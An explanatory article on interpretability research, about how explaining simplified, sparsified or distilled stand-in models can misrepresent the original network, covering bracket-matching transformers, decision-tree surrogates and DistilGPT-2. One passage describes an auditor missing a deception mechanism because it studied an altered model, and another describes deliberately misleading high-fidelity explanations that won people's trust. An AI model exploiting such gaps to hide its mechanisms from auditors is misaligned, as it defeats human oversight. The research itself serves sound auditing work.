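# When making a network interpretable changes the network being explained

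## Explaining a network by way of an altered version of it

Interpretability research studies how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. People design the training procedure, but the procedure sets the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the network computes. Nobody knows in advance what those numbers will do. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that looks for the internal steps between an input and an output.

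In many interpretability methods, researchers first simplify the trained network, retrain it, add a readable layer, or train a more legible stand-in, and then explain the result. Here, the *original model* is the network they set out to explain, and the *altered model* is whatever they analyse in its place. The explanation applies to the original only so far as the two models work in the same way, which is often hard to establish.

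### What a transformer computes

Most of this work concerns transformers, the type of network behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model takes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Training adjusts the weights to lower the next-token loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that followed, averaged over a large body of text.

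Inside, the model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. That vector begins what Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe as the residual stream: a running sum, one for each token position, that serves as a shared channel between layers. A layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and each part reads from the stream and adds its result back in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer as follows, leaving out a rescaling step called layer normalization:

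h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

After the last layer, the model converts the stream into one score per possible token. These scores are called logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities.

Each attention head computes a weight for the current token and every earlier one, then copies a weighted mix of information from those positions to the current one. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) gives the example of a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later repeats the word "Aunt". Certain heads pick out the token that followed "Aunt" the first time, and the model predicts "Sally".

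The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream's vector by a matrix to get a much longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original length. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry in the long list is the activation of one neuron.

### Why its parts are hard to read

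Some neurons in a transformer stand for one concept, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated concepts. This makes the transformer much harder to interpret.

A leading explanation is superposition, the storage of more features than a layer has dimensions. A feature here is a unit of description, usually a direction in activation space, meant to stand for one concept. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed the effect in very small networks, including one that had to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. The network kept only the two most important features when all five were active most of the time, but when each was rarely active, it stored extra features along directions that were not at right angles. The features then interfered with one another a little, but they seldom occurred together,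 and a ReLU filtered out much of the noise. The paper proposes that real networks are noisy simulations of much larger, sparser ones, which helps explain why so many researchers try to build the larger, sparser network and interpret that instead.

It is still an open question whether large language models work this way. Barez and colleagues describe superposition as a hypothesis and cite work in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though the network had enough neurons to give each feature its own. The residual stream is crowded, though, because an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, about 100 neurons have written to the stream for every dimension it has.

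Nonlinearities cause a separate difficulty. For example, a neuron that computes ReLU(a + b − 1) outputs 0 when one input is 1 and the other is 0, but outputs 1 when both are 1. No fact determines how much of that output a contributed on its own. The same problem arises in attention, because softmax makes each weight depend on all the scores. A large model stacks dozens of these steps, so an exact account of how one component affects another many layers later soon involves nearly everything in between.

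### Changing the model first

Researchers have tried six broad ways around these obstacles:

- *Simplifying*: they replace a complicated part of the model with a plainer one whose behaviour they can write down.
- *Imitating*: they train a separate model of a readable kind, such as a decision tree, to reproduce the original's outputs, and such a copy is called a surrogate.
- *Inserting a bottleneck*: they add a layer that lets information through only in a readable form, for instance as scores for named concepts.
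- *Fine-tuning*: they remove an awkward component and continue training until the model has adjusted to the loss.
- *Sparsifying*: they push most of the weights or attention links to zero, so that few connections remain to trace.
- *Substituting layers*: they swap the MLP layers for transcoders, wide networks with few active units that predict the same layer outputs.

### The inference from the altered model to the original

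However the alteration is done, the argument that follows has the same form:

1. The altered model produces some behaviour by mechanism M.
2. The altered model matches the original in respect R.
3. Therefore the original model produces the behaviour by mechanism M.

Researchers can support the first premise by studying the altered model, which they made legible for that purpose, and the second by measurement. Whether the conclusion follows depends on what R is. If R is "predicts the same next token on 10,000 test prompts", the conclusion follows only if no mechanism other than M could have produced those predictions. That is a strong claim, and counting matching tokens does not support it. If R includes the internal steps, the conclusion follows almost trivially, but R is then very hard to measure.

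Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, compare the practice to the use of model organisms in biology, where researchers study a convenient species and apply the findings to another based on a similarity they seldom test. They mainly argue that judging a substitute by whether its behaviour matches the original's supports conclusions only about differences that behaviour can reveal. Two mechanisms that always agree in the tests count as equally faithful, even if the readable parts of the substitute correspond to nothing in the original.

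Barez and colleagues call this the proxy fidelity problem and give the example of an auditor who searches an altered model for a mechanism that produces deception and finds none. The original may still contain one, because the altered model may produce the same outputs in a different way. Failing to find a mechanism in the altered model is therefore weak evidence about the original, whereas finding one at least gives researchers something specific to look for there.

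The danger also depends on whether the altered model is meant to explain what the original network represents or what it computes, a distinction Olah (2025) draws in an informal research note, *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*. New features that accurately describe a layer's activations may be an awkward basis for understanding the computation, but they do not mislead anyone about what the activations contain. A model that replaces the computation can have readable features and low error on ordinary data, yet still get its results by a different mechanism, which may diverge from the original on unusual inputs.

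### Four grades of match

R can be weak or strong, and it is useful to distinguish four grades:

- *Same outputs on familiar inputs.* The models agree on data like that used to fit the altered one.
- *Same outputs on new inputs.* The models also agree out of distribution, on inputs unlike any used in training or fitting.
- *Same response to interventions.* When researchers deliberately change corresponding internal activations in both models, both outputs change in the same way.
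- *Same intermediate steps.* The internal states of the two models correspond at each stage of the computation. The degree to which this holds is the altered model's *mechanistic faithfulness*.

The grades run roughly from weak to strong, but meeting a stronger grade does not always mean meeting the weaker ones. For example, two models could match step by step on familiar inputs and still differ on new ones.

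There is a wide range between the first two grades. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, contrasts a surrogate that agrees with its teacher on a finite set of points with one that must equal the teacher on every input in the domain. For some simple classes of model, algorithms can enforce full equality. A language model has far too many possible inputs to enumerate, so in practice researchers have only a sample, and the strength of their evidence depends on how varied that sample is.

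Agreement between two models' outputs can overstate their agreement on which parts of the input matter. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven language models on yes-or-no questions about short passages. The researchers recorded how strongly each model favoured "yes", then deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and recorded how far the answer shifted. Across all pairs of models, one model's preferences accounted for a median of 72% of the variation in the other's, but its shifts accounted for a median of only 45% of the variation in the other's shifts. Part of that gap arises because both models tend to favour "yes" when the right answer is "yes". On questions that both models got right, the gap could reverse. The study used existing models from four families, some of them closely related, and did not train any of them to imitate another, so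 the figures don't estimate how well a purpose-built surrogate would do.

Predicting the effects of interventions inside a model requires more than matching its outputs. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built altered models that, with correction terms added for one particular prompt, reproduce the original's activations and outputs on that prompt exactly. They warn that the mechanisms may still differ, and compare this to approximating a curve near a single point, where the fit is perfect but may fail further away. So they disturb the internal activations and check whether the effects agree in both models. They call this agreement "mechanistic faithfulness", a narrower sense of the term than the one above, but a measurable one.

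Šekrst and Geld note that such tests are more informative when researchers measure the effect in the original model, because a substitute that misdescribed the computation would tend to predict effects that don't appear there. But the features that guide the intervention still come from the substitute, so Šekrst and Geld think this only reduces the problem.

### Two ways to sort a list

Olah illustrates the problem with sorting, for which many algorithms return the same result. Insertion sort takes the items one by one and moves each left into its place among the items already handled. Bubble sort goes through the whole list, swaps any neighbours that are out of order, and repeats until a pass makes no swaps. To compare them, we can run both on the list 4, 3, 2, 1 and pause each after its first round.

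| | Insertion sort | Bubble sort |
|---|---|---|
| List after one round | 3, 4, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1, 4 |
| Final output | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Final output if someone changes the 3 to 0 at the pause | 0, 1, 2, 4 | 0, 1, 2, 4 |
| Final output if someone changes the 3 to 9 at the pause | 1, 2, 9, 4 | 1, 2, 4, 9 |

Comparing outputs cannot distinguish insertion sort from bubble sort, since both sort every list correctly. An intervention can, but only if it is well chosen. Changing the 3 to 0 leaves the handled items in order, and both algorithms finish correctly. Changing it to 9 puts the first two items of the insertion sort out of order, and insertion sort never goes back to check them, whereas bubble sort corrects the order on its next sweep. Comparing the intermediate lists distinguishes the algorithms immediately. Olah remarks that forcing two sorting algorithms to have the same memory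 contents after every step would probably force them to be the same algorithm.

Whether two models take the same steps depends on how finely the steps are divided. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) represents bubble sort as a network of variables that determine one another, then merges variables until only a map from unsorted lists to sorted ones remains. At that level of detail, insertion sort and bubble sort are the same. *Intensional Constructed Numbers* (2017) goes further and challenges anyone who thinks the two are different algorithms to prove it, since there is no agreed definition of an algorithm to settle the matter. Researchers who claim that two models take the same steps therefore need to specify the level of detail they are using.

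A similar dispute arises with neural networks. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add whole numbers modulo 59, which is like adding hours on a clock with 59 hours. The networks represented the numbers as points on a circle. The paper reports that a network with ordinary attention then added the two angles, which it calls the "Clock" algorithm. It reports that a network with attention fixed at a constant instead averaged the two points and computed which slice of the circle the midpoint fell in, which it calls the "Pizza" algorithm. The midpoint is closer to the centre when the two numbers are far apart, so a Pizza network's logit (its score for an answer) should depend on that distance when the answer is correct. On a scale from 0 to 1, where low values mean strong dependence, the network with constant attention measured 0.17 and the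 other 0.85. Comparing the networks' logits would reveal this difference, but comparing only their final answers would not.

Two later papers dispute that Clock and Pizza are different algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) accepts that the low-level circuits may differ but argues that both carry out one abstract procedure, much as two programs can run the same search with different data structures. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) denies even the low-level difference. It examines neurons in groups, rather than singly, in the trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had released. In both networks the inputs to a group of neurons formed the same flat disc, the shape expected of Pizza, and the paper concludes that Clock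 does not arise naturally in practice. Because this is direct evidence from the same networks, the 2023 result is a poor example of two networks with proven differences in mechanism. The dispute also shows how hard it is to judge the strongest grade of match, even for single-layer networks on a task that anyone can do by hand.

### Explaining a model or making a legible one

Not everyone who alters a model needs to draw conclusions about the original from the altered version. Barez and colleagues distinguish between taking existing models apart and designing models whose structure is easier to read from the start. Someone with the second aim can study the new model for its own sake. If they deploy it in place of the old one, their explanation is already about the model in use. The new model has to perform well enough, but its relation to any earlier model is a side issue. Someone who wants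 to know why a particular existing model behaves as it does still needs the inference from the altered version to the original.

The same technique can serve either aim, so it helps to check which one a given result supports. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) describes further training that concentrates a behaviour in a small circuit, a set of connected components that together produce the behaviour. The paper warns that such a circuit can fit the adapted model without reproducing the original. Across 96 runs, though, the circuit chose the same answer as the unmodified model on a median of 96.5% of held-out test examples. For one grammatical task in GPT-2, a small language model from OpenAI, the condensed circuit's output probabilities were much closer to the original's than those of a matched circuit taken from the unmodified weights (a KL divergence of 0.056 against 0.50, where zero would mean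 identical probabilities). That is a good result for anyone who wants a compact model of the task. It does not show how GPT-2 itself does the task, because it compares only outputs, and the original may still spread the work over components that the condensed circuit leaves out.

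## Simplified attention in a bracket-matching transformer

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested how far a simplified model's agreement with the original on familiar inputs carries over to new ones. They trained transformers small enough to control closely, simplified their attention, and measured how often each simplified version made the same predictions as the original, first on data resembling the training set and then on data that differed from it in known ways. They call the drop in agreement from the first kind of data to the second a generalization gap.

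### The task and the model

The main task uses a Dyck language, a set of strings of correctly nested brackets. Every opening bracket has a closing partner of the same type, and the most recently opened bracket closes first, so ([]){} is allowed and ([)] is not. The language has 20 types of bracket, and the training strings are nested at most 10 deep. The model reads from left to right and predicts the next token. It cannot predict with certainty whether another bracket will open, but if one closes, the earlier brackets determine its type.

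There are three kinds of test string:

- *Seen structures.* The string is new, but its pattern of opening and closing occurred in training. For example, ([]) and {<>} share the pattern open, open, close, close.
- *Unseen structures.* The pattern itself did not occur in training.
- *Unseen depths.* The brackets nest more deeply than in training.

Long patterns rarely recur by chance, so strings with seen structures tend to be short. Some of the difference between the first two sets may therefore be due to length.

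The model has two layers with one attention head each, and its internal vectors have 32 entries. A transformer of this shape can solve the task with a short algorithm, which Friedman and colleagues write out by hand. The first layer works out the depth at each position, meaning the number of brackets opened so far minus the number closed. The second layer looks back for the most recent opening bracket at the current depth, and the model predicts its partner. (OpenAI researchers later found a circuit that counts brackets in a transformer with sparse weights.)

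Take the unfinished string ( [ ] { < > as an example:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | ( | [ | ] | { | < | > |
| Depth after the token | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The current depth is 2. Two opening brackets have that depth, the [ at position 2 and the { at position 4. The later one is {, so the next closing bracket must be }. The head has to attend to the { rather than the < at position 5, which is more recent but at depth 3, or the [, which is at depth 2 but already closed.

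### Three ways to simplify the head

An attention head compares a query, a vector for the current position, with a key vector for each position it can attend to. The dot product of the query and a key is that position's score, and softmax turns the scores into attention weights. Friedman and colleagues simplified this step in three ways.

1. *Projection.* They collected keys and queries and applied singular value decomposition, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors is largest. If the rows of a matrix X are the vectors, the decomposition is X = UΣVᵀ, and the first k columns of V, written V_k, are the k leading directions. Replacing each query q with V_kV_kᵀq, and doing the same to the keys, discards everything outside those directions. No other choice of k directions loses less, on average, on the vectors used for the fit.
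2. *Clustering.* They sorted the vectors into groups with k-means, an algorithm that places a chosen number of centres so that each vector lies close to one of them. They then replaced each key and query with its nearest centre, so that the head can tell apart only as many kinds of key as there are centres.
3. *One-hot attention.* They gave the highest-scoring position a weight of 1 and every other position a weight of 0.

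Friedman and colleagues fitted the projection and clustering on 1,000 training sequences, and different sequences would have given different directions and cluster centres. One-hot attention, by contrast, applies the same rule regardless of the data.

The bracket string shows how a fitted simplification can be wrong without producing visible errors on familiar data. Suppose depth 3 was so rare in the fitting sample that k-means gave depths 2 and 3 a single centre. On the string `( [ ] {`, the simplified head attends to the latest opening bracket in that merged group, `{`, and correctly predicts `}`. On `( [ ] { <`, it attends to `<` and correctly predicts `>`. It fails only after the string has returned from depth 3 to depth 2. On `( [ ] { < >`, it attends to the `<` at position 5 and predicts `>`, although that bracket has already been closed. A test set with few such strings would show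 almost perfect agreement.

### Agreement on familiar and unfamiliar strings

On seen structures, nearly 100% of the simplified model's predictions matched the original's after projection onto only four dimensions. Someone who saw only this result might plot those four dimensions and treat the plot as a nearly complete account of how the head finds its bracket.

The four-dimensional version agreed with the original model less often on unseen structures, which the original handled almost perfectly. The other 28 dimensions therefore contain something the original needs for these strings but mostly doesn't need for familiar ones. An explanation based on the four-dimensional version would understate how well the original generalizes.

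One-hot attention erred in the opposite direction, slightly outperforming the original on unseen depths, so an explanation based on it would overstate the original's reliability. The string from the table suggests why. If the second-layer head scores { at 4, [ at 2, ( at 1 and < at 0, and the closing brackets negligibly low, softmax gives { a weight of about 0.83. If a longer string adds 50 opening brackets that each score 0, the softmax weight on { drops to about 0.47, while one-hot attention keeps it at 1 because { still has the highest score.

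*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that this kind of spreading is a property of softmax. Heads that look sharply focused on ordinary samples lose that focus on larger inputs. Replacing such a head with one that always picks a single position removes this weakness of the original, even though the change looks harmless on ordinary samples.

### What the simplified versions leave out

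Friedman and colleagues also found that when a head attended to the wrong bracket, that bracket's depth tended to differ from the correct one's by an even number. Every token changes the depth by one, so depth alternates between odd and even along the string. A model can get the parity of the depth from position alone, but telling depth 8 from depth 10 requires an accurate count. The errors suggest that simplification preserves parity better than exact depth.

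Singular value decomposition ranks directions by how much the data varies along them, which need not reflect how much the model depends on them. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Representation biases* with a small network trained to report two properties of its input, one easy to compute and one hard. The network learned both perfectly and used both in the same way, to give a yes-or-no answer. Yet the easy property accounted for over 50% of the variance in the last layer before the output, and the hard one for only about 5%. The leading components separated the examples by the easy property and showed almost no trace of the hard one. Part of the imbalance arose because the network learned the easy property first, and training it on the hard one first narrowed the gap.

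Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) have since provided more direct evidence from the bracket task. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, they trained two-layer, one-head models on the same language and on harder versions of it. The second-layer head typically put at least 98% of its weight on the matching bracket. Blocking that attention link in the harder versions reduced accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1, while blocking a random link reduced it by 0.014. One-hot attention therefore describes this head closely on ordinary strings.

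They also trained probes, simple readout models, to recover depth and distance from the internal vectors. Removing a few of the directions that the probes relied on from the residual stream hardly affected accuracy, but removing eight corresponding directions from the queries and keys lowered the attention weight on the matching bracket by 0.778. Keeping only those directions was also harmful. The lookup therefore needs the readable directions but also depends on others, so an altered model that kept only what researchers can read would break the mechanism. These directions come from probes rather than singular value decomposition, so this result parallels the earlier one but does not replicate it.

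One of the additional training runs reached comparable accuracy with the lookup in the first layer instead of the second. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) proves that a large enough random transformer can be pruned to approximate any given transformer, so studying such models one component at a time may reveal little about the whole.

### Code completion

Bracket matching is an artificial task, so Friedman and colleagues repeated the test on models that complete computer code. They trained the models on Java functions and tested them on other programming languages. The simplified versions again matched the original models better on Java than on the other languages.

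The gap was widest for "algorithmic" predictions, such as closing a bracket or repeating a name. To repeat a variable's name, a model has to find one particular place in the preceding code and copy from it. A small error in the attention scores can make the head attend to a different name, and the prediction is then completely wrong. Slightly misplaced attention matters little when the model is finishing a common keyword, because the last few characters are usually enough to predict the rest. An average over all predictions hides much of the problem because it mixes many easy completions with the predictions whose mechanism a researcher would most want to explain.

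### Does it matter if the fit is only local?

One could reasonably reply that Friedman and colleagues fitted their projections to one kind of data and never claimed they would work beyond it. Engineers often use approximations that hold only within a limited range. If the question is how a model handles ordinary Java, its behaviour on other languages is irrelevant.

That is a fair defence of a description but a weaker one of a claim about mechanism. The unseen structures used the same brackets as the training data in a new order, and the original model handled them almost perfectly. If it uses one procedure for both sets, a simplified version that works on only one of them has left out part of that procedure. *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training, makes the related argument that an interpretation that has found a real mechanism should keep predicting behaviour when researchers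 change the data in ways that preserve the mechanism but break the shortcuts. However, the original model may use different procedures for the two sets, in which case the local account could be right about its own set.

A component can also look unimportant on familiar data but matter a great deal on other data. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to judge strings with a single type of bracket. Two rules fit the training data equally well. A model could check that the numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal, or that the brackets nest properly. The string )( satisfies the first rule but not the second. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar data, but they applied different rules to strings like )(. Li and colleagues then forced every attention head to attend equally to all earlier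 tokens. Accuracy on familiar data fell by only 0.6% on average, while accuracy on the new strings changed substantially, rising in some models and falling in others. The two effects had a correlation of just 0.24. Tests on familiar data alone would therefore have made the simplified models look like good substitutes for the originals.

In practice it is also hard to say where a distribution ends. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, looked for circuits in three pretrained language models, using variants of the same task that differed in wording, complexity or subject matter. They tested each circuit by ablating everything outside it, which makes the circuit an altered model fitted to one variant. In only 43 of 136 pairs of variants did both circuits work on the other variant's examples. In 86 pairs only one did, and in 7 neither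 did. For one model, a circuit fitted to questions about the first object in a list recovered 93% of the original model's behaviour on those questions, but only 27% on questions about the eighth.

A natural remedy is to refit the simplification whenever the data change. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, analyse what goes wrong without refitting. Suppose we keep the r directions in which a layer's activations are largest on familiar data, and let Δ measure how far that subspace lies from the best r directions for the new data. Let L be the average squared length of what a projection discards from the new activations. Then

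(γ/2)Δ² ≤ L(old directions) − L(new directions) ≤ ((λ₁ − λ_d)/2)Δ²

The λs are the eigenvalues of the new activations' second-moment matrix, and they measure how large the activations are along each of the matrix's main directions. λ₁ is the largest, λ_d is the smallest, and γ is the difference between the r-th eigenvalue and the next. If γ is above zero, any mismatch between the subspaces adds reconstruction error, and the added error grows with the square of the mismatch. The theorem covers only how well a projection reconstructs the activations, not how much the model's predictions will change.

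Lim and colleagues applied the idea to transcoders and sparse autoencoders, wide networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a few active features and reconstruct them. In GPT-2, on prompts designed to induce false statements, swapping in an unadapted transcoder changed the next-token loss by 0.0473. Refitting the transcoder on about 2,000 activation vectors from the new data reduced the change to 0.0014. Rotating its output directions into the right subspace was not enough, and it worsened the result on a test that ablates the most important features (0.44, against 0.74 with no adaptation). Refitting helps, but it requires a sample of the new inputs, which researchers do not have if they want to predict how a model will behave in a situation nobody has seen.

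Some of the divergence on new inputs comes from the original model rather than the altered one. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) found that replacing a single word with a synonym could change most of the 20 most active features in a sparse autoencoder for GPT-2. But GPT-2's own next-token prediction also changed for 21% of such replacements.

Studying a model on familiar data can also help predict its behaviour on unfamiliar data. Li and colleagues found that models whose attention tracked nesting on ordinary strings usually applied the nesting rule to new strings, even when that attention pattern worked against the rule. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) reports that features that causally affect a language model's answers on familiar data predict its correctness on new data better than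 features without a causal role. Both studies based their predictions on the original model's internals and checked them against its behaviour on the new inputs.

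## Decision trees and smaller networks trained to imitate a model

The simplified transformers in the last section still used the original model's weights. A surrogate is a separate model trained to imitate the original's outputs, and it need not share any of those weights. Researchers call this training distillation, and usually call the original the teacher and the surrogate the student. *Fidelity* is the share of inputs on which the two give the same answer, so it measures only output agreement.

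The standard loss for classifiers comes from a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, write it as a weighted sum:

L = α L_label + (1 − α) L_imitation

L_imitation = −τ² Σⱼ pⱼ log qⱼ

L_label is the ordinary loss on the true labels. In the second term, p is the original's probability for each class j and q is the surrogate's, both computed after dividing the logits by a temperature τ. A higher temperature flattens the probabilities, which gives the surrogate a clearer signal about how the original ranks the less likely classes. For example, logits of 4, 2 and 0 become probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at τ = 1, but 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 at τ = 4. For a given original, L_imitation is lowest when q equals p, and no term in the loss refers to how either model computes its probabilities.

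### Two kinds of tree

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) introduced TREPAN, an algorithm that builds a decision tree to imitate a trained network. A decision tree puts an input through a sequence of tests until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. Ordinary tree-building algorithms run short of examples near the bottom of the tree, because only a few examples reach each test there. TREPAN avoids this by generating new inputs and using the network to label them.

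1. It labels the training examples with the network's answers.
2. It picks the leaf where a further split could add most fidelity, scoring each leaf as reach × (1 − fidelity). Reach is the share of inputs that arrive there. A leaf with 40% of the inputs and 90% fidelity scores 0.04, so it waits behind one with 10% of the inputs and 50% fidelity, which scores 0.05.
3. It collects at least 1,000 inputs that would arrive at that leaf, making up as many as it needs, and chooses a test that separates the network's answers well. A test can take the form "at least 2 of these 3 conditions hold".
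4. It stops splitting a leaf once nearly all inputs there get the same answer, and stops altogether at 15 tests.

Craven and Shavlik tried this on four tasks. C4.5, in the table, is a standard algorithm that learns a tree from the true labels.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
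| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

Craven and Shavlik conclude that the trees "accurately describe the networks' concept representations". By "concept" they mean the function from inputs to classes, so the claim is more modest than it sounds today. The fidelity figures also need a baseline, because two accurate models often agree even if neither imitates the other. If the promoter tree and its network made their errors independently, their accuracies imply that they would agree on about 80% of cases, not far below the reported 85.7%. The same calculation for heart disease gives 72%, against a reported 94.1%. The heart-disease tree therefore agrees with its network much more often than accuracy alone would explain, but the evidence for the promoter tree is weaker.

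Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, built a decision tree whose tests give probabilities. Each internal node has a filter w, with one weight per pixel, and a bias b. The node sends an image x to the right with probability σ(β(x·w + b)), where σ maps any number to between 0 and 1 and β sets how sharp the decision is. Each leaf holds a fixed set of class probabilities. Because every step is smooth, gradient descent can adjust all the filters and leaves together. Training lowers the mismatch between each leaf's probabilities and the target, weighted by the chance of reaching that leaf. The targets combine the true labels with the neural network's predictions. To explain a classification, one lists the filters on the path to the most probable leaf.

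On handwritten digits, the network reached 99.21% accuracy. A decision tree of depth 8 reached 94.45% when trained on the labels alone and 96.76% when trained with the network's help. The second tree must therefore disagree with the network on at least 2.45% of test images, although the network is wrong on only 0.79%.

The filters are easy to read. At one node in a smaller tree, only 3s and 8s remained, and the filter detected the two strokes that would close a 3 into an 8. In a tree for the game Connect 4, the first filter separated games played at the edges of the board from games played in the centre. Frosst and Hinton treat this as a discovery about the game and do not claim that the network divides games in the same way. They write that the tree imitates the network's function but "works in a completely different way". They also use the tree in place of the network to classify new cases,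 so their explanations are about the tree rather than the network.

### High fidelity from the wrong feature

Suppose a model approves an application exactly when feature A is present. A surrogate approves exactly when feature B is present, and the two features match on 95% of inputs. For 1,000 applications the counts might be:

| A | B | Applications | Original | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
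| yes | yes | 475 | approve | approve |
| no | no | 475 | reject | reject |
| yes | no | 25 | approve | reject |
| no | yes | 25 | reject | approve |

Suppose a model decides applications using only feature A, and a surrogate trained to imitate it uses only feature B, which matches A in 950 of 1,000 applications. The surrogate's fidelity is 95%, but it shows the wrong cause and mispredicts the model's decision on all 50 applications where A and B differ. An applicant who acquired B because of the surrogate would gain nothing. Testing on 100,000 applications from the same source would only confirm the 95%, and if the population changed so that A and B matched 60% of the time, fidelity would drop to 60%.

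A surrogate that used A would score 100%, so training should favor A, and the error must have some other cause. A may be missing from the surrogate's inputs, too complicated for a small tree to express, or so closely correlated with B in the sample that the two can't be told apart. TREPAN partly protects against the last problem because it generates each feature of an artificial input separately, which breaks up most correlations. However, the tree may then use some of its 15 tests on combinations of features that never occur. Examining the disagreements also helps, since A and B differ in all 50.

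Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) prove in *How do I fool you?* that an explanation can have perfect fidelity and still mislead. Their proof uses two features, x₁ and x₂, that are always equal in the input distribution. The model outputs 1 when x₂ ≥ 0 and the explanation outputs 1 when x₁ ≥ 0, so they use different features, but there are no disagreements on inputs from that distribution to examine.

They then tested whether such explanations mislead people. Using records of about 32,000 defendants released on bail, they built a model that relied on race and gender and ignored earlier time in jail and earlier failures to appear in court, both of which the law students in their study considered relevant. This "black box" was really a readable list of rules, so they could show it directly to some participants. Other participants saw one of three imitations, and everyone said whether they would trust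 the underlying model enough to deploy it.

| What participants saw | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Imitation with race, gender and the relevant features | 98.9% | 10% |
| Imitation with none of these features | 97.3% | 70% |
| Imitation with the relevant features only | 98.2% | 88% |

Only 41 people took part, about ten per row, so the percentages are imprecise, but the gap between the first two rows and the last two is very large, even though the instructions warned that the explanations were correlational. Lakkaraju and Bastani built the misleading imitations on purpose, so the study doesn't show how often honest attempts mislead people. It does show that 98% fidelity doesn't prevent an imitation from misleading them, which supports Cynthia Rudin's case for using models that are interpretable from the start in high-stakes decisions.

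### Fidelity is hard to reach

A surrogate can fail to match the original network even when it is the same size. Stanton and colleagues gave the surrogate exactly the same architecture as the original. With LeNet-5, a small network for handwritten digits, the two agreed on more than 99% of test images. With ResNet-56, a much deeper network, on photographs in 100 classes, agreement stayed below 80% even after they added 50,000 synthetic images to the training set. When the original was a group of five such networks, the best of many training recipes reached 86% agreement.

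They also ran a control that addresses the baseline problem in TREPAN's figures. They used the same procedure to train a second surrogate to imitate a different model, then measured how often it agreed with the first model. In many cases, it agreed nearly as often as the surrogate trained to imitate the first model. Much of the measured fidelity therefore came from the surrogate and the original both classifying the same images correctly.

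The mismatch came mainly from training. In a simplified test with a 20-layer network, surrogates failed to match the original even on the images used for distillation, with 79% agreement after the usual 300 passes through the data and 83% after 5,000. A surrogate with the original's weights would have matched it perfectly, but training reached that solution only when Stanton and colleagues started the surrogate at least 37.5% of the way from random weights to the original's final ones. Starting from the original's initial weights made the internal activations slightly more similar but left test agreement at 77%.

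*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) later varied the amount of training data across several datasets, but fidelity still always fell short of 100%. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that distillation brings a surrogate's responses closer to the original's than ordinary fine-tuning does, but that this closeness correlates only weakly with the surrogate's task performance. A good task score is therefore poor evidence even that the surrogate's outputs match the original's.

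### Inside a distilled language model

Researchers can now compare the internals of the two models. The usual pair is GPT-2, which has 12 layers, and DistilGPT-2, a 6-layer version trained to imitate it. In *Distilled Circuits*, Haskins and Adams (2025) traced how each model continues a number sequence embedded in filler text, such as "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2". They ablated one attention head at a time and measured how much this reduced the logit difference between the correct next number and the last number given.

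| Role of the head | Fall in GPT-2 | Fall in DistilGPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Detects repeated items | 28% | no counterpart found |
| Detects numbers | 33% | 88% |
| Carries numbers to the final position | 42% | 73% |
| Attends to the last number, to find its successor | 35% | 78% |

DistilGPT-2 has heads with three of the four roles, but depends on each of them far more than GPT-2 does. Someone who studied only DistilGPT-2 would conclude that the behaviour almost disappears without the number-detecting head, but GPT-2 keeps two thirds of its preference without the corresponding head. One MLP in DistilGPT-2 appears to do what two do in GPT-2, and a GPT-2 MLP that pushed towards the wrong number has no close match in DistilGPT-2.

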